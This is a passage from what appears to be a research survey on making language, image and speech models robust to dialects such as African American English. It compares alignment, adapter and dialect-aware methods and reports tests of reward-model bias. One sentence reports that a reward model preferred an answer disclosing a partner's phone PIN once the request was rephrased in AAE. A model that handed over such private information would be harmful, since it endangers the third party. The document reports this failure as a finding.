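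Xiao and colleagues replaced both TADA's distance between pairs and its critic with this measure. Their version averaged 77.3 on AAE, compared with 77.4 for TADA in the same experiment and 73.0 with no dialect adapter. The two methods did not differ statistically significantly on any task.

So TADA's gains don't require an adversary. The result also suggests that the critic-only version collapsed because of instability, since the Sinkhorn version also compares sets and worked well. But conditions favoured the Sinkhorn version, because both sets came from the same 1,000 sentences and RoBERTa probably already represents most translations similarly. The transport plan with the smallest total distance will therefore usually match the right sentences. It may still mismatch a sentence such as "She be late" if RoBERTa initially represents it as something close to "She is late".

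CoLA scores were also unstable between the two experiments. The same kind of model, RoBERTa with a task adapter trained on SAE, scored 14.1 on AAE CoLA in Held and colleagues' experiment but about zero in this one. With TADA, it scored 29.5 in the first and 24.5 in the second.

The paper mainly aimed to adapt a model to dialects that have no training text. Its method, HyperLoRA, uses linguists' descriptions of the dialects instead. It represents each dialect as a list of numbers, one per grammatical feature, from 1 for an obligatory feature to 0 for an absent or unrecorded one. These numbers match the rates at which Multi-VALUE applies its rules. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, converts the list into an adapter.

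The adapters use LoRA, which leaves a model's large weight matrices unchanged and adds a correction to each, made by multiplying two much smaller matrices. During training, the hypernetwork produces adapters for four dialects, and the Sinkhorn divergence measures how well each one aligns its dialect with SAE. The hypernetwork then produces an adapter for a fifth dialect from its feature list, without any text in that dialect.

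| Unseen dialect | Mean score without HyperLoRA | With HyperLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Chicano English | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Indian English | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Nigerian English | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Singaporean English | 72.1 | 72.5 |

These gains are small. There was a statistically significant improvement in only three of the 35 comparisons (five dialects on seven tasks), and one or two significant differences would be likely by chance. CoLA accounted for more than 90% of the AAE gain, and the other six tasks improved by 0.1 points on average.

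The linguistic descriptions seem to help. On Singaporean English, a single adapter trained on the other four dialects without feature lists averaged 71.3, worse than using no dialect adapter. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the descriptions are worth about 250 example sentences per dialect, but they measured this only on the duplicate-question task. The equivalent was about 50 sentences for AAE and about 25 for Singaporean English.

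### Real conversations instead of rules

TADA and HyperLoRA are both trained and tested on text from Multi-VALUE, so an adapter can do well by learning to undo Multi-VALUE's rules, whether or not it helps with text that dialect speakers write. *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter* (Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein, 2024) tested alignment on real speech instead.

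The researchers used transcripts of people playing Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it or certain related words, and another guesses it. They hid the word wherever it occurred and trained models to predict it. Speakers of Indian, Nigerian and US English had played with the same words, so the researchers could pair the transcripts. They treated two conversations about the same word as a positive pair and two about different words as a negative pair.

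LoRDD keeps the US representation of the hidden word fixed and trains an adapter on the Indian or Nigerian one. Its loss pulls positive pairs together and pushes negative pairs apart unless they are already dissimilar enough. Unlike TADA's distance, this loss penalises merging different meanings. LoRDD has no critic, and it uses Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are much larger than RoBERTa and can generate text.

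The table gives the average share of words that the two models predicted correctly. For comparison, models trained and tested on US conversations got 44.8%.

| Training | Indian English | Nigerian English |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the dialect only | 27.2% | 31.3% |
| Conversations in the dialect and US English | 32.2% | 38.9% |
| Same, with alignment on rule-made pairs | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Same, with alignment on real pairs | 35.7% | 41.9% |

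LoRDD closed about half of the gap for Indian English and nearly four fifths for Nigerian English. But much of that improvement came from training on more conversations. Alignment on real pairs contributed 3.5 points for Indian English and 3.0 for Nigerian English.

Alignment on rule-made pairs raised performance by 0.6 points for Indian English and lowered it by 1.8 for Nigerian English, even though it used 97 positive pairs, compared with 11 real pairs for Indian English and 13 for Nigerian English. This is the most direct evidence that the source of the pairs matters, and it casts some doubt on how much TADA would help real users. But the evidence is thin. The test sets had 160 Indian and 194 Nigerian conversations, so a difference of three percentage points is only five or six conversations. The task, guessing a hidden noun, also depends little on aspect or tone, and nobody ran the experiment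 on AAE.

### Words with a second meaning

TADA's rules change grammar but not vocabulary. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) instead changed only vocabulary, writing pairs of image-generator prompts that differ in a single word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". Two speakers of the dialect had to agree that the prompts in each pair meant the same thing.

Some dialect words have a different meaning in SAE. In AAE, "whip" can mean a car, and image generators given "A man driving his whip" often failed to draw a car. If a developer aligns "whip" with "car", the generator may stop drawing whips when an SAE speaker asks for one.

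Zhou and colleagues measured this problem directly. They trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the part that turns a prompt into vectors, with different combinations of three losses:

1. The first loss makes the vector of each dialect prompt point in the same direction as the original encoder's vector for its SAE translation.
2. A second loss penalises changes in how ordinary image captions relate to one another and to a set of images.
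3. A third loss, called polysemy control, takes SAE prompts that use a word like "whip" in its standard sense and keeps their vectors where the original encoder put them.

They scored the images with VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a description. For dialect prompts, they compared the picture with the prompt's SAE translation.

| Losses used | Dialect prompts | SAE prompts with the word's other sense | Ordinary SAE captions |
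|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Dialect pairs | 78.0 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| Dialect pairs and captions | 78.1 | 53.4 | 71.7 |
| All three | 77.7 | 71.2 | 74.8 |

Alignment alone solved the dialect problem but badly damaged the model's handling of the same words in their standard senses. Adding polysemy control reversed nearly all of that damage and barely lowered scores on dialect prompts overall. The drop was larger than average for AAE, whose score rose from 60.1 to 75.2 with dialect pairs alone, then fell to 72.6 with all three losses. That is very close to the original model's 72.9 on the SAE versions of the same prompts.

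So alignment can merge meanings that a model previously kept apart, but a developer who knows which meanings are at risk can prevent this. The remedy works because the rest of the prompt usually shows which meaning is intended. The encoder can learn that "whip" means a car in "driving his whip" without changing how it represents the word in other contexts.

But polysemy control protects SAE meanings from the dialect, and DialectGen doesn't test whether meanings that only the dialect expresses survive. Before writing prompts, Zhou and colleagues excluded culture-specific words with no SAE equivalent. Speakers then rejected 35.9% of the prompts, either because the pair didn't match in meaning or because the dialect prompt could also make sense in SAE. The benchmark therefore leaves out the hardest cases for alignment, which are words without a counterpart and truly ambiguous sentences.

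A similar penalty could in principle protect habitual "be". It would require pairs of sentences such as "She be late" and "She is late", and a loss that keeps their vectors apart.

An alternative is to translate the prompt into SAE before generating the image. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 do this, the dialect score rose only to 64.6. Language models sometimes "corrected" dialect words they took for typing errors or chose the wrong sense of a word. "A guy feeling blur", which means a confused guy in Singaporean English, became "a blurry guy".

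### Does accuracy require similar representations?

Alignment methods are based on the assumption that more similar representations lead to better results on dialect text. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) tested how closely similarity is related to results in German, Italian and Arabic. They continued training the language model Llama-2-7B on ordinary web text in each language, sometimes after distorting it, for example by inserting, deleting or swapping letters. This training used no dialect text and no critic. They then trained simple classifiers on standard text and tested them on dialects.

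Training on text with random letter changes improved accuracy on dialects by an average of 4.3 points across nine combinations of language and task. It also made the representations of standard and dialect sentences more similar, and the increases in similarity correlated with the gains in accuracy (0.81). This suggests that similarity and accuracy can rise together even when the dialects are not deliberately aligned.

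However, training on the same text without distortion improved accuracy by 2.8 points. Those gains were only weakly related to how similar the representations were, and were instead associated with the model getting better at predicting text in the language. Making representations more similar can therefore improve dialect accuracy, but it isn't necessary.

The German results may not apply to AAE. The German dialects tested differ from the standard largely in spelling, and changing letters imitates those differences well. A model that learns to ignore spelling loses little information. In AAE, however, "She late" and "She be late" differ by a word that changes the meaning.

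*DADA* (2023) trains nearly 200 adapters, one for each grammatical feature, rather than a single adapter that matches dialect to the standard. It combines these adapters as the text requires. This design might let a developer adapt a model to missing "is" without changing how it handles habitual "be", although the reported gains are in overall accuracy.

In *Improving Dialect Robustness in Large Language Models via LoRA and Mixture-of-Experts*, Maheshwari, Rajpoot and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for Australian, British and Indian English on labelled examples, without pulling any of them towards a standard. Across five open models, the separate adapters scored an average of 2.7 points higher than one shared adapter at detecting sarcasm on Reddit, but 1.5 points lower at detecting sentiment there. Separate adapters therefore helped on the task that depends more on tone, but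 results varied so much between models that this could be a coincidence.

### What the tests could not detect

Most of the evidence for TADA and HyperLoRA comes from RoBERTa, which is small by current standards and classifies text rather than holding conversations. The gap they addressed persists in larger models. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) gave three open models with four to eight billion weights the GLUE tests in SAE and in rule-generated AAE. Before any adaptation, all three scored about 10 to 12 points lower in AAE. Nobody has shown that TADA's adapters would narrow that gap. Painter and colleagues also point out that TADA, HyperLoRA and LoRDD address only how models handle dialect in their input, so the experiments don't show whether an aligned model could still write in the dialect.

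Like other text from Multi-VALUE, the dialect versions of GLUE do not test whether a model preserves meanings specific to a dialect. Each sentence keeps the label of its SAE original, so a model could treat every "be" as "is", lose the habitual meaning, and score just as well.

Some rule-made pairs do convey the dialect meaning. In VALUE, "He ate a long time ago" can become "He been ate", so the standard sentence includes the meaning that "been" adds. An adapter trained on enough such pairs might learn the AAE meaning correctly. The GLUE averages can't show whether it does, because they combine sentences whose label depends on "been" or "be" with sentences whose label doesn't.

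GLUE's format would suit such a test, because some of its tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. "She is often late" follows from "She be late" but not from "She late", and the reverse is true of "She is late now". A model whose adapter had merged the two AAE sentences would have to give the same answers for both, so it would get two of these four questions wrong. None of the adapter studies reports a test of this kind.

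## Experiments that give a model dialect information instead of removing it

The opposite approach is to train a model to recognise dialect so that it can tell AAE from offensive language. In the main study of this idea, a classifier trained this way wrongly flagged slightly fewer harmless AAE posts, but training it on several kinds of offence helped more. Although that study didn't include an adversary, other studies have directly compared dialect awareness with removal on tweets and accented speech. Neither approach is consistently better, and in speech recognition, adding transcribed recordings helps far more than either.

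### Learning to tell dialect from offence

Human annotators who knew a tweet's dialect were less likely to say that it could offend someone. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, tried to give a classifier similar information about dialect. One of their examples, "We was at some random-ass bar", may not be lewd in a conversation between AAE speakers, but people might find a similar use of "ass" obscene elsewhere.

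Spliethöver and colleagues used about 45,000 online posts. Annotators had labelled whether each post was offensive, whether the offence was intentional, whether the post was lewd, whether it targeted a social group and whether its author belonged to that group. The posts had no dialect labels, so the researchers trained a dialect detector on TwitterAAE and used it to label each post's dialect.

The classifier has one encoder, which all the tasks share, and a separate output layer for each task. Training works as follows:

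1. The encoder turns a post into a vector.
2. The output layer for offensiveness makes a prediction from the vector, and its errors adjust both that layer and the encoder.
3. The output layer for dialect predicts whether a post is AAE. Its errors adjust the encoder too, in the direction that makes dialect easier to predict.
4. Training alternates between the tasks.

Step 3 is the adversarial set-up without the gradient reversal. After training, the dialect layer is no longer needed, and the classifier takes only the text as input.

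The table shows the results for offensiveness, averaged over five training runs. F1 combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of relevant posts it flags. The F1 here is the average of the scores for offensive and inoffensive posts, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | F1, AAE / other | Harmless posts flagged, AAE / other | Offensive posts caught, AAE / other |
|---|---|---|---|
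| Offensiveness only | .787 / .854 | 37.2% / 19.0% | 91.8% / 89.3% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | .808 / .851 | 35.4% / 19.3% | 93.8% / 89.1% |
| All five labels | .816 / .860 | 33.1% / 18.1% | 93.4% / 89.6% |
| All five labels and dialect | .806 / .856 | 35.3% / 18.9% | 93.5% / 89.6% |

Adding the dialect task to the offensiveness classifier narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 18.2 to 16.1 points. It also widened the gap in the share of offensive posts caught, from 2.5 to 4.7 points, because the classifier caught more of the offensive AAE posts. Judged by the labels, this helps everyone who reads AAE posts. But if annotators wrongly labelled some harmless AAE posts as offensive, some of the extra catches are mistakes.

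Training on all five labels without dialect did better on nearly every measure, and adding the dialect task to that version undid part of the gain. The five labels constrain one another, since a post can't be intentionally offensive without being offensive. The single-task classifiers predicted intentional offense without offensiveness 59 times, while the multi-label ones never did. Adding the dialect task to single-task training had mixed effects on the other labels, raising F1 on AAE from .786 to .790 for intent and lowering it from .842 to .836 for lewdness.

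All of these figures depend on the dialect detector, which supplied the training labels and determined which posts counted as AAE in the evaluation. On a test set that was half AAE, it recognised 74% of the AAE tweets and mislabelled 19% of the others as AAE. Only 2% of tweets in the full test set were AAE, and at that share the same error rates would mean that more than nine in ten tweets it labels AAE are something else. The true share of AAE among the 45,000 posts is unknown, so the "AAE" column may include many posts in other varieties.

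The dialect task also does little to teach the encoder what AAE sentences mean. "She late" and "She be late" are both AAE, so a model can identify the dialect perfectly while treating them as the same sentence. The task trains the encoder to detect the "be", which an adversary would train it to hide, but detecting the word doesn't require learning what it means.

### Awareness against removal on the same tweets

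*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compared removing dialect information with supplying it, using the happy and sad tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. Its gated model has three encoders: one for all tweets, one for AAE and one for SAE. A dialect label selects the AAE or SAE encoder, and the classifier combines that encoder's vector with the shared encoder's. The model needs this label even after training.

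The training tweets were split evenly by dialect and by sentiment, but dialect and sentiment were correlated. Han and colleagues therefore also tried balanced training, which discards tweets until each sentiment has equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets. The gap in the table is the recognition gap from the erasure experiments, in percentage points.

The last column comes from *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software package for comparing such methods. The same research group reran some of the methods with more careful tuning.

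| Method | Accuracy / gap, Han and colleagues | Accuracy / gap, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.6% / 31.0 | 72.3% / 38.8 |
| One adversary | 74.3% / 22.2 | 75.6% / 10.7 |
| Several different adversaries | 74.5% / 18.5 | 75.6% / 9.6 |
| Balanced training | 74.0% / 21.5 | 75.4% / 12.3 |
| Gated model | 64.8% / 65.2 | Not tested |
| Gated model with balanced training | 74.9% / 13.8 | Not tested |

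Without balanced training, the gated model more than doubled the gap. If one dialect's training tweets are mostly happy, a classifier that receives the dialect label can learn to predict "happy" for that dialect. Balanced training removes this shortcut, and with it the gated model beat every adversary in the original experiment. A larger ordinary network with balanced training still had a gap of 20.9 points, so the improvement didn't come from the gated model's extra size.

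The gated model's advantage may disappear against a better-tuned adversary. One well-tuned adversary reached a gap of 10.7 points, smaller than the gated model's 13.8. But the two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the gaps with no remedy and with balanced training also differ between them. Until someone reruns the gated model under the same conditions, it is unclear which approach is better on these tweets.

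Han and colleagues reduced the gap to 7.1 points, at 73.5% accuracy, by adjusting how much the gated model used each dialect encoder. Their settings suggest that dialect awareness did not produce this result, although it looks like the best evidence for awareness. They put 99% of the weight on the wrong dialect's encoder for one dialect and 64% for the other. This mismatch served to cancel the correlation the model had learned in training, which can make outputs fairer without improving how the model interprets AAE.

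### Accents in speech recognition

Speech recognition has the cleanest comparisons, but accents are an easier case for invariance than grammar. When two people read the same sentence in different accents, the correct transcript is the same, so a recogniser can ignore the accent without losing any words. It can't ignore habitual "be", which is part of the transcript. None of the accent experiments below tested AAE as a separate group.

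Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition*, trained a Mandarin recogniser on 360 hours of mostly standard speech and added 100 hours from a province with a strong accent. A second output layer predicted whether speech was accented. They could switch from accent detection to adversarial training by changing only the sign of this layer's training weight, from −0.03 to 0.03. The table gives the percentage of characters the recogniser got wrong.

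| Accent | Transcripts of accented speech | No accent task | Detection | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | None | 15.62 | 15.45 | 14.72 |
| Hunan | None | 19.34 | 18.99 | 17.90 |
| Fujian | None | 23.58 | 23.73 | 22.86 |
| Sichuan | Human | 10.29 | 10.45 | 10.38 |
| Hunan | Human | 13.52 | 13.58 | 13.80 |
| Fujian | Human | 16.54 | 16.54 | 16.04 |

Without transcripts, the adversary did better than detection on all three accents. With transcripts, it helped only on Fujian speech. Transcripts mattered much more than the adversary. When Sun and colleagues used 600 hours of speech from six provinces, the average error rate on the six accents fell from 17.28% to 16.61% with an adversary and no transcripts, and to 10.60% with transcripts and no adversary.

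In *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) ran the same comparison with speaker identity instead of accent, and the sign of the weight mattered even less. The recogniser got 5.9% of words wrong on the test recordings with no speaker task, and between 5.6% and 5.9% with one, whether the weight was positive or negative. On a second set of recordings, neither version helped. Adi and colleagues suggest that both versions act as a general constraint that stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. So when a dialect task improves a classifier, as it did for Spliethöver and colleagues, the model may not be using the dialect information.

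#### Accents the recogniser has never heard

A recogniser that relies on accent labels has trouble with new accents. In *REDAT*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this at Amazon with 23,000 hours of US, British and Indian English, with Australian English as the unseen accent. They published only relative error rates, so in the table, 100 is the error rate on native US speakers for a recogniser trained on all the speech without accent information.

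| Training | US native / non-native | British native / non-native | Australian (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speech pooled | 100.0 / 147.2 | 131.5 / 157.4 | 139.3 |
| Accent label as input | 98.1 / 152.8 | 128.4 / 154.0 | 157.4 |
| Accent label as a learned vector | 99.1 / 144.2 | 128.4 / 153.4 | 156.9 |
| Adversary | 98.5 / 144.8 | 129.3 / 156.7 | 137.3 |
| Adversary with graded accent labels | 97.3 / 140.9 | 130.9 / 144.0 | 138.8 |

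On known accents, the ordinary adversary and the label-based recognisers performed about equally well. On Australian speech, the adversary made 13% fewer errors than the recogniser with accent labels as input, but only 1% fewer than simple pooling. Most of the 13% difference therefore comes from giving Australian speech the wrong label. Graded labels, which can mark speech as partly one accent and partly another, helped non-native speakers most.

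Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues (2023), in *Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks*, built a recogniser that needs accent labels only in training. It learns a codebook, a set of 50 vectors, for each of five accents. During training, it uses the codebook that matches the speaker's accent. For new speech, it tries all five and keeps the transcript with the best score. The table gives the percentage of words wrong after training on 100 hours of speech.

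| Accent | No accent task | Detection | Adversary | Codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In training** | | | | |
| Australia | 13.8 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Canada | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| England | 15.7 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| Scotland | 13.4 | 13.7 | 15.5 | 9.7 |
| US | 13.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| **Unseen** | | | | |
| Africa | 21.5 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| Hong Kong | 27.2 | 28.1 | 27.0 | 25.7 |
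| India | 29.4 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Ireland | 21.4 | 21.5 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| Malaysia | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 30.9 |
| New Zealand | 19.9 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Philippines | 26.1 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| Singapore | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 |
| Wales | 17.9 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

The codebooks matched or beat the adversary on every accent, and their overall error rate was significantly lower in statistical tests (18.2% against 18.7%). Training the recogniser to detect accents didn't help on its own, so the benefit depends on how the model uses accent information. The strongest result, on Scottish speech, comes from less than ten minutes of test recordings. The advantage shrank with more training data. With about 620 hours, the error rate was 9.55% with the best codebooks, 9.73% with an adversary and 9.75% with neither, and the codebooks were slightly worse than the plain recogniser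 on the accents in the training data.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Thai, Dhruv and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR*, report results that clearly favor invariance on English spoken by native speakers of six other languages. Their non-adversarial method pulls together the representations of the same sentence read by different speakers and pushes apart those of different sentences, much as LoRDD did with conversations. They compare it with *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), which trains one adapter per accent and combines them.

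| Recogniser | Words wrong, known accents | Words wrong, unseen accent |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper with accent adapters | 11.77% | 12.55% |
| wav2vec 2.0, ordinary training | 10.47% | 9.98% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with matched sentences | 9.14% | 7.41% |

The recognisers start from different pretrained models, and wav2vec 2.0 beat the accent-aware system even before Thai and colleagues added their method. Only the last two rows can be compared fairly, and that comparison shows that matching sentences helps but doesn't test whether accent awareness does. The unseen-accent test is also easier than it looks, because the training data included most of the same sentences, read by speakers with other accents.

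Other recent results are less favourable to invariance. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), the speech recogniser Whisper got an average of 26.7% of words wrong across many English accents after ordinary fine-tuning. An objective that favours features which work equally well for every accent raised this to 38.3% and widened the gap between the best and worst accents from 30.1 to 53.2 points. A combination of fairness objectives lowered the error rate to 24.1%, with a gap of 30.8 points. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a similar failure in Parekh's *ACES* (2026), where partly removing accent information from a trained recogniser increased both the overall error rate and the gap between accents. According to the survey, accent is entangled with information the recogniser needs.

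Training a separate model for each accent also has a drawback, because each model learns from less speech. In *PAREDA* (2026), a set of recorded research discussions, tuning the smallest version of Whisper on Indian speakers alone gave an error rate of 12.6% on Indian speech, compared with 11.9% after tuning on all accents together.

### When the dialect detector is wrong

A dialect-aware model usually needs a dialect label, and a wrong label can be worse than none. Prabhu and colleagues tested this by forcing their recogniser to use a single codebook. On Scottish speech, it got 10.2% of words wrong with the Scottish codebook and 18.1% with the Australian one, compared with 13.4% for the plain recogniser. When an accent classifier chose the codebook, the overall results were no better than those from adversarial training.

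Some designs can be used without a dialect label for each input. Spliethöver and colleagues' classifier needs dialect labels only during training, although errors in the training labels still affect it. Han and colleagues found that giving the two dialect encoders equal weight was a reasonable default when the dialect is unknown. The codebook recogniser tries every option and can check which transcript best fits the sound. This is harder to copy in toxicity detection, because a toxicity classifier has no similar evidence for choosing between "offensive" and "harmless".

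Dialect labels are also crude, since many people mix AAE and SAE in one message. Graded labels may help, as they did for non-native speakers in Hu and colleagues' study. *GLoRIA* (2026) replaces dialect categories with a speaker's geographical location, so that a recogniser can adapt to gradual changes across a region. That suits regional dialects better than AAE, whose speakers live all over the US, often alongside people who don't speak it.

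Even a correct dialect label may not help if the model uses it badly. In *Efficient Dialect-Aware Modeling and Conditioning for Low-Resource Taiwanese Hakka Speech Processing* (2026), a speech recogniser that put the dialect's name before its transcript identified the dialect correctly 88.9% of the time but got 10.5% of characters wrong. Repeating the name throughout the sequence cut the character error rate to 2.7%.

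### Profiling and unequal treatment

A program that detects AAE can also be used to roughly guess a writer's race. An employer could use it to screen applicants, or police could use it to choose accounts to watch, without asking anyone their race. Shen and colleagues note that privacy rules and ethical concerns can make group labels hard to collect. Han and colleagues say they used only self-identified attributes, but the dialect labels on their tweets came from TwitterAAE's statistical model.

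This is a serious objection to building dialect detectors, but it applies to removal too, because an adversary is a dialect detector that developers need dialect labels to train. Using TADA also requires knowing when to switch its adapter on. Discarding the detector after training reduces the risk in either case. Dialect may still be easy to recover from the remaining encoder, but that is also true of ordinary language models.

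The other worry is that a dialect-aware system may apply different standards to different groups. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* describes a system that does so explicitly. A general classifier judges every post. If it flags a post that a dialect detector considers AAE, a second classifier, trained on AAE posts, makes the final decision. Other flagged posts get no second review, so someone could try to get an abusive post through by adding AAE spellings.

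Defenders can reply that a single standard already treats the groups unequally if it is less accurate for one of them. In their view, checking "random-ass bar" with a second classifier corrects a known error, much as a court might call an interpreter for one witness and not another. This argument is persuasive if the second classifier interprets AAE more accurately, but less so if it was trained on the same skewed labels. Identical posts get identical treatment, whoever wrote them, if the system infers dialect from the text, but they can get different results if it takes the dialect label from a user's profile.

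Telling a general-purpose language model a writer's dialect may bring out prejudice instead of helping it understand the writer. Kondapally (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, distinguishes covert bias, which appears when a model sees only the text, from overt bias, which appears when the prompt names the dialect or group. To remedy covert bias, Kondapally proposes training the model to give the writers of matching AAE and SAE tweets identical scores for personal traits. This training aims to make the model's answers invariant to dialect, which doesn't require erasing dialect information from its representations.

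## Tests of current models: internal similarity, accuracy and judgements of speakers

Language models that weren't trained to align AAE and SAE already represent the two versions of a text similarly. But they solve fewer problems correctly in AAE, and they rate AAE writers as less intelligent and less polite. Making the representations more alike therefore may not lead to equal treatment.

### Similar vectors that still reveal the dialect

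In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used Multi-VALUE's rules to convert SAE passages into AAE and four other dialects. Yang then compared each version with the original using an embedding model, a small model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity to the original was above 0.98 for every dialect, higher than for any of the typos or translations Yang tried on the same passages.

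AAE that people had written themselves was further away. The table compares SAE rewrites of AAE tweets with several other texts.

| What the SAE tweet was compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same tweet with 5% of characters replaced at random | 0.956 |
| Same tweet with random characters inserted | 0.951 |
| The AAE original | 0.92 |
| Same tweet with 15% of characters deleted | 0.840 |
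| Same tweet in one of six other languages | 0.534 to 0.872 |
| An unrelated text | 0.41 |

Text generated by rules may again make the dialects look closer than they are in people's own writing, although the two collections also differ in subject and style. Even the score of 0.98 shows only that the embedding model recognises roughly what a text is about. Yang used unrelated texts as the low end of the scale and didn't test similar sentences that differ in meaning, such as "She late" and "She be late". Those two might also score very high, which would suggest that the model misses the difference in meaning.

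The dialect can also be detected even when the internal vectors are highly similar. Yang trained a linear probe on vectors from nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, taken just before each model answered a reasoning problem. The probe identified the dialect at least 99% of the time for every model. Each problem came in both dialects, so the topic couldn't reveal the dialect, as it may have in the tweet experiments.

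A probe can identify dialect accurately even when paired texts have very similar vectors. Suppose that a model gives an AAE text the vector (10, 1) and its SAE version the vector (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, because cosine similarity depends mostly on the large numbers. If every pair differs in this way, a probe that checks only whether the second number is positive will always be right.

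### Closer than typos, but less accurate

ReDial is a set of 1,200 problems in programming, logic, maths and planning, each written in both SAE and AAE. Yang scored eight models on it, and all did worse in AAE. When they reasoned step by step, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAE, so it made about a third more mistakes in AAE.

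To compare accuracy with similarity, Yang also tested smaller models on versions of the SAE problems that contained typos or were translated. In the models' final layer, the AAE versions were closer to the SAE originals than the typo and translated versions. Yet AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points on average, while the typos and translations lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

One possible reason is that this similarity score averages over all the words in a text, while an answer can depend on a single word. If a model misreads one "been" in a hundred-word problem, the average vector hardly changes but the answer may be wrong. Yang didn't test this explanation.

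Another possible cause is the way models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AAE needs slightly more tokens, about 0.07 more per word. But when Yang made nine models read the problems letter by letter, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. Splitting the text differently after training therefore doesn't close the gap, though a model trained on single letters from the start might behave differently.

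These results show that high average similarity isn't enough for equal accuracy, but they don't show that alignment fails. Yang compared different kinds of altered text in the same models and trained none, so the study doesn't show how AAE accuracy changes when training moves AAE closer to SAE, which is what a developer needs to know. Srivastava and Chiang did train models, and in their experiments on other languages, similarity and dialect accuracy mostly rose together. Both findings can hold if similarity helps but other factors also affect accuracy.

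### What the gradients show

A language model trains on a text by predicting each token from the ones before it. The gradient is the list of adjustments to the model's weights that would improve those predictions. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either would change the model in similar ways.

Yang calculated gradients for nine models without using them to update the models. Gradients from the AAE and SAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for gradients from unrelated SAE problems. Yang concludes that AAE content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE content.

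That claim is stronger than the results support. The model has to predict the exact tokens, so its gradient depends on spelling and grammar as well as content. SAE problems with 15% of their characters deleted scored 0.36 against the originals, and problems with random capital letters scored 0.34, although capitals don't change the content. Unrelated SAE problems share a spelling system and a multiple-choice format, which probably makes their gradients more alike. The comparison shows that these models respond very differently to the surface form of AAE, but it doesn't show that they miss its meaning.

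AAE was harder for the models to predict. Their average loss was 0.56 higher than in SAE, so they typically gave the actual next token about 43% less probability. But gradient similarity didn't predict mistakes. It averaged 0.348 on problems that a model solved in both dialects and 0.354 on the rest, so a developer would have no reason to expect better answers from raising it.

### Reward models

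After a model has learned to predict text, developers often use a reward model to turn it into a chatbot. The reward model scores answers in place of human raters, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. If the scores depend on dialect, the chatbot can pick up the same bias.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to convert the prompts and answers into AAE grammar and spelling. All 17 models chose the better answer less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model chose a refusal when the user asked in SAE for a partner's iPhone PIN, but chose an answer that supplied "1234" when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

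Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models simply score SAE higher than AAE. On the rule-made pairs, all 17 models gave the SAE version higher scores, often by a large margin. They then tried 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, that people had translated into SAE. Six models scored the SAE version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no significant difference. Much of the apparent bias against AAE could therefore be a response to rule-made text, or to AAE in a chatbot's answers, where these models rarely encounter it. The tweets aren't a clean test either, because the models scored them without a prompt.

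Even when the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored the SAE answer higher than the same answer converted to AAE by rules. Training with such a model would tend to push a chatbot towards replying in SAE.

Yang tested ten reward models by attaching the same correct answer to the AAE and SAE versions of each ReDial problem. Eight showed a significant overall preference for one dialect, but not always the same one. Across all ten, scores tended to be higher for SAE on programming problems and for AAE on logic and planning, with no clear preference on maths. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Two reward models from the same developer differed in whether the underlying Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions, and one favoured SAE while the other favoured AAE.

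A fixed bonus for AAE would therefore make matters worse on some tasks. It is also unclear how much these preferences matter in practice. Training usually depends on how the reward model ranks several answers to the same prompt, and a slightly higher score for one version of the question may not change that ranking. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying because it reflects errors in ranking the answers themselves.

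### Judging people by how they write

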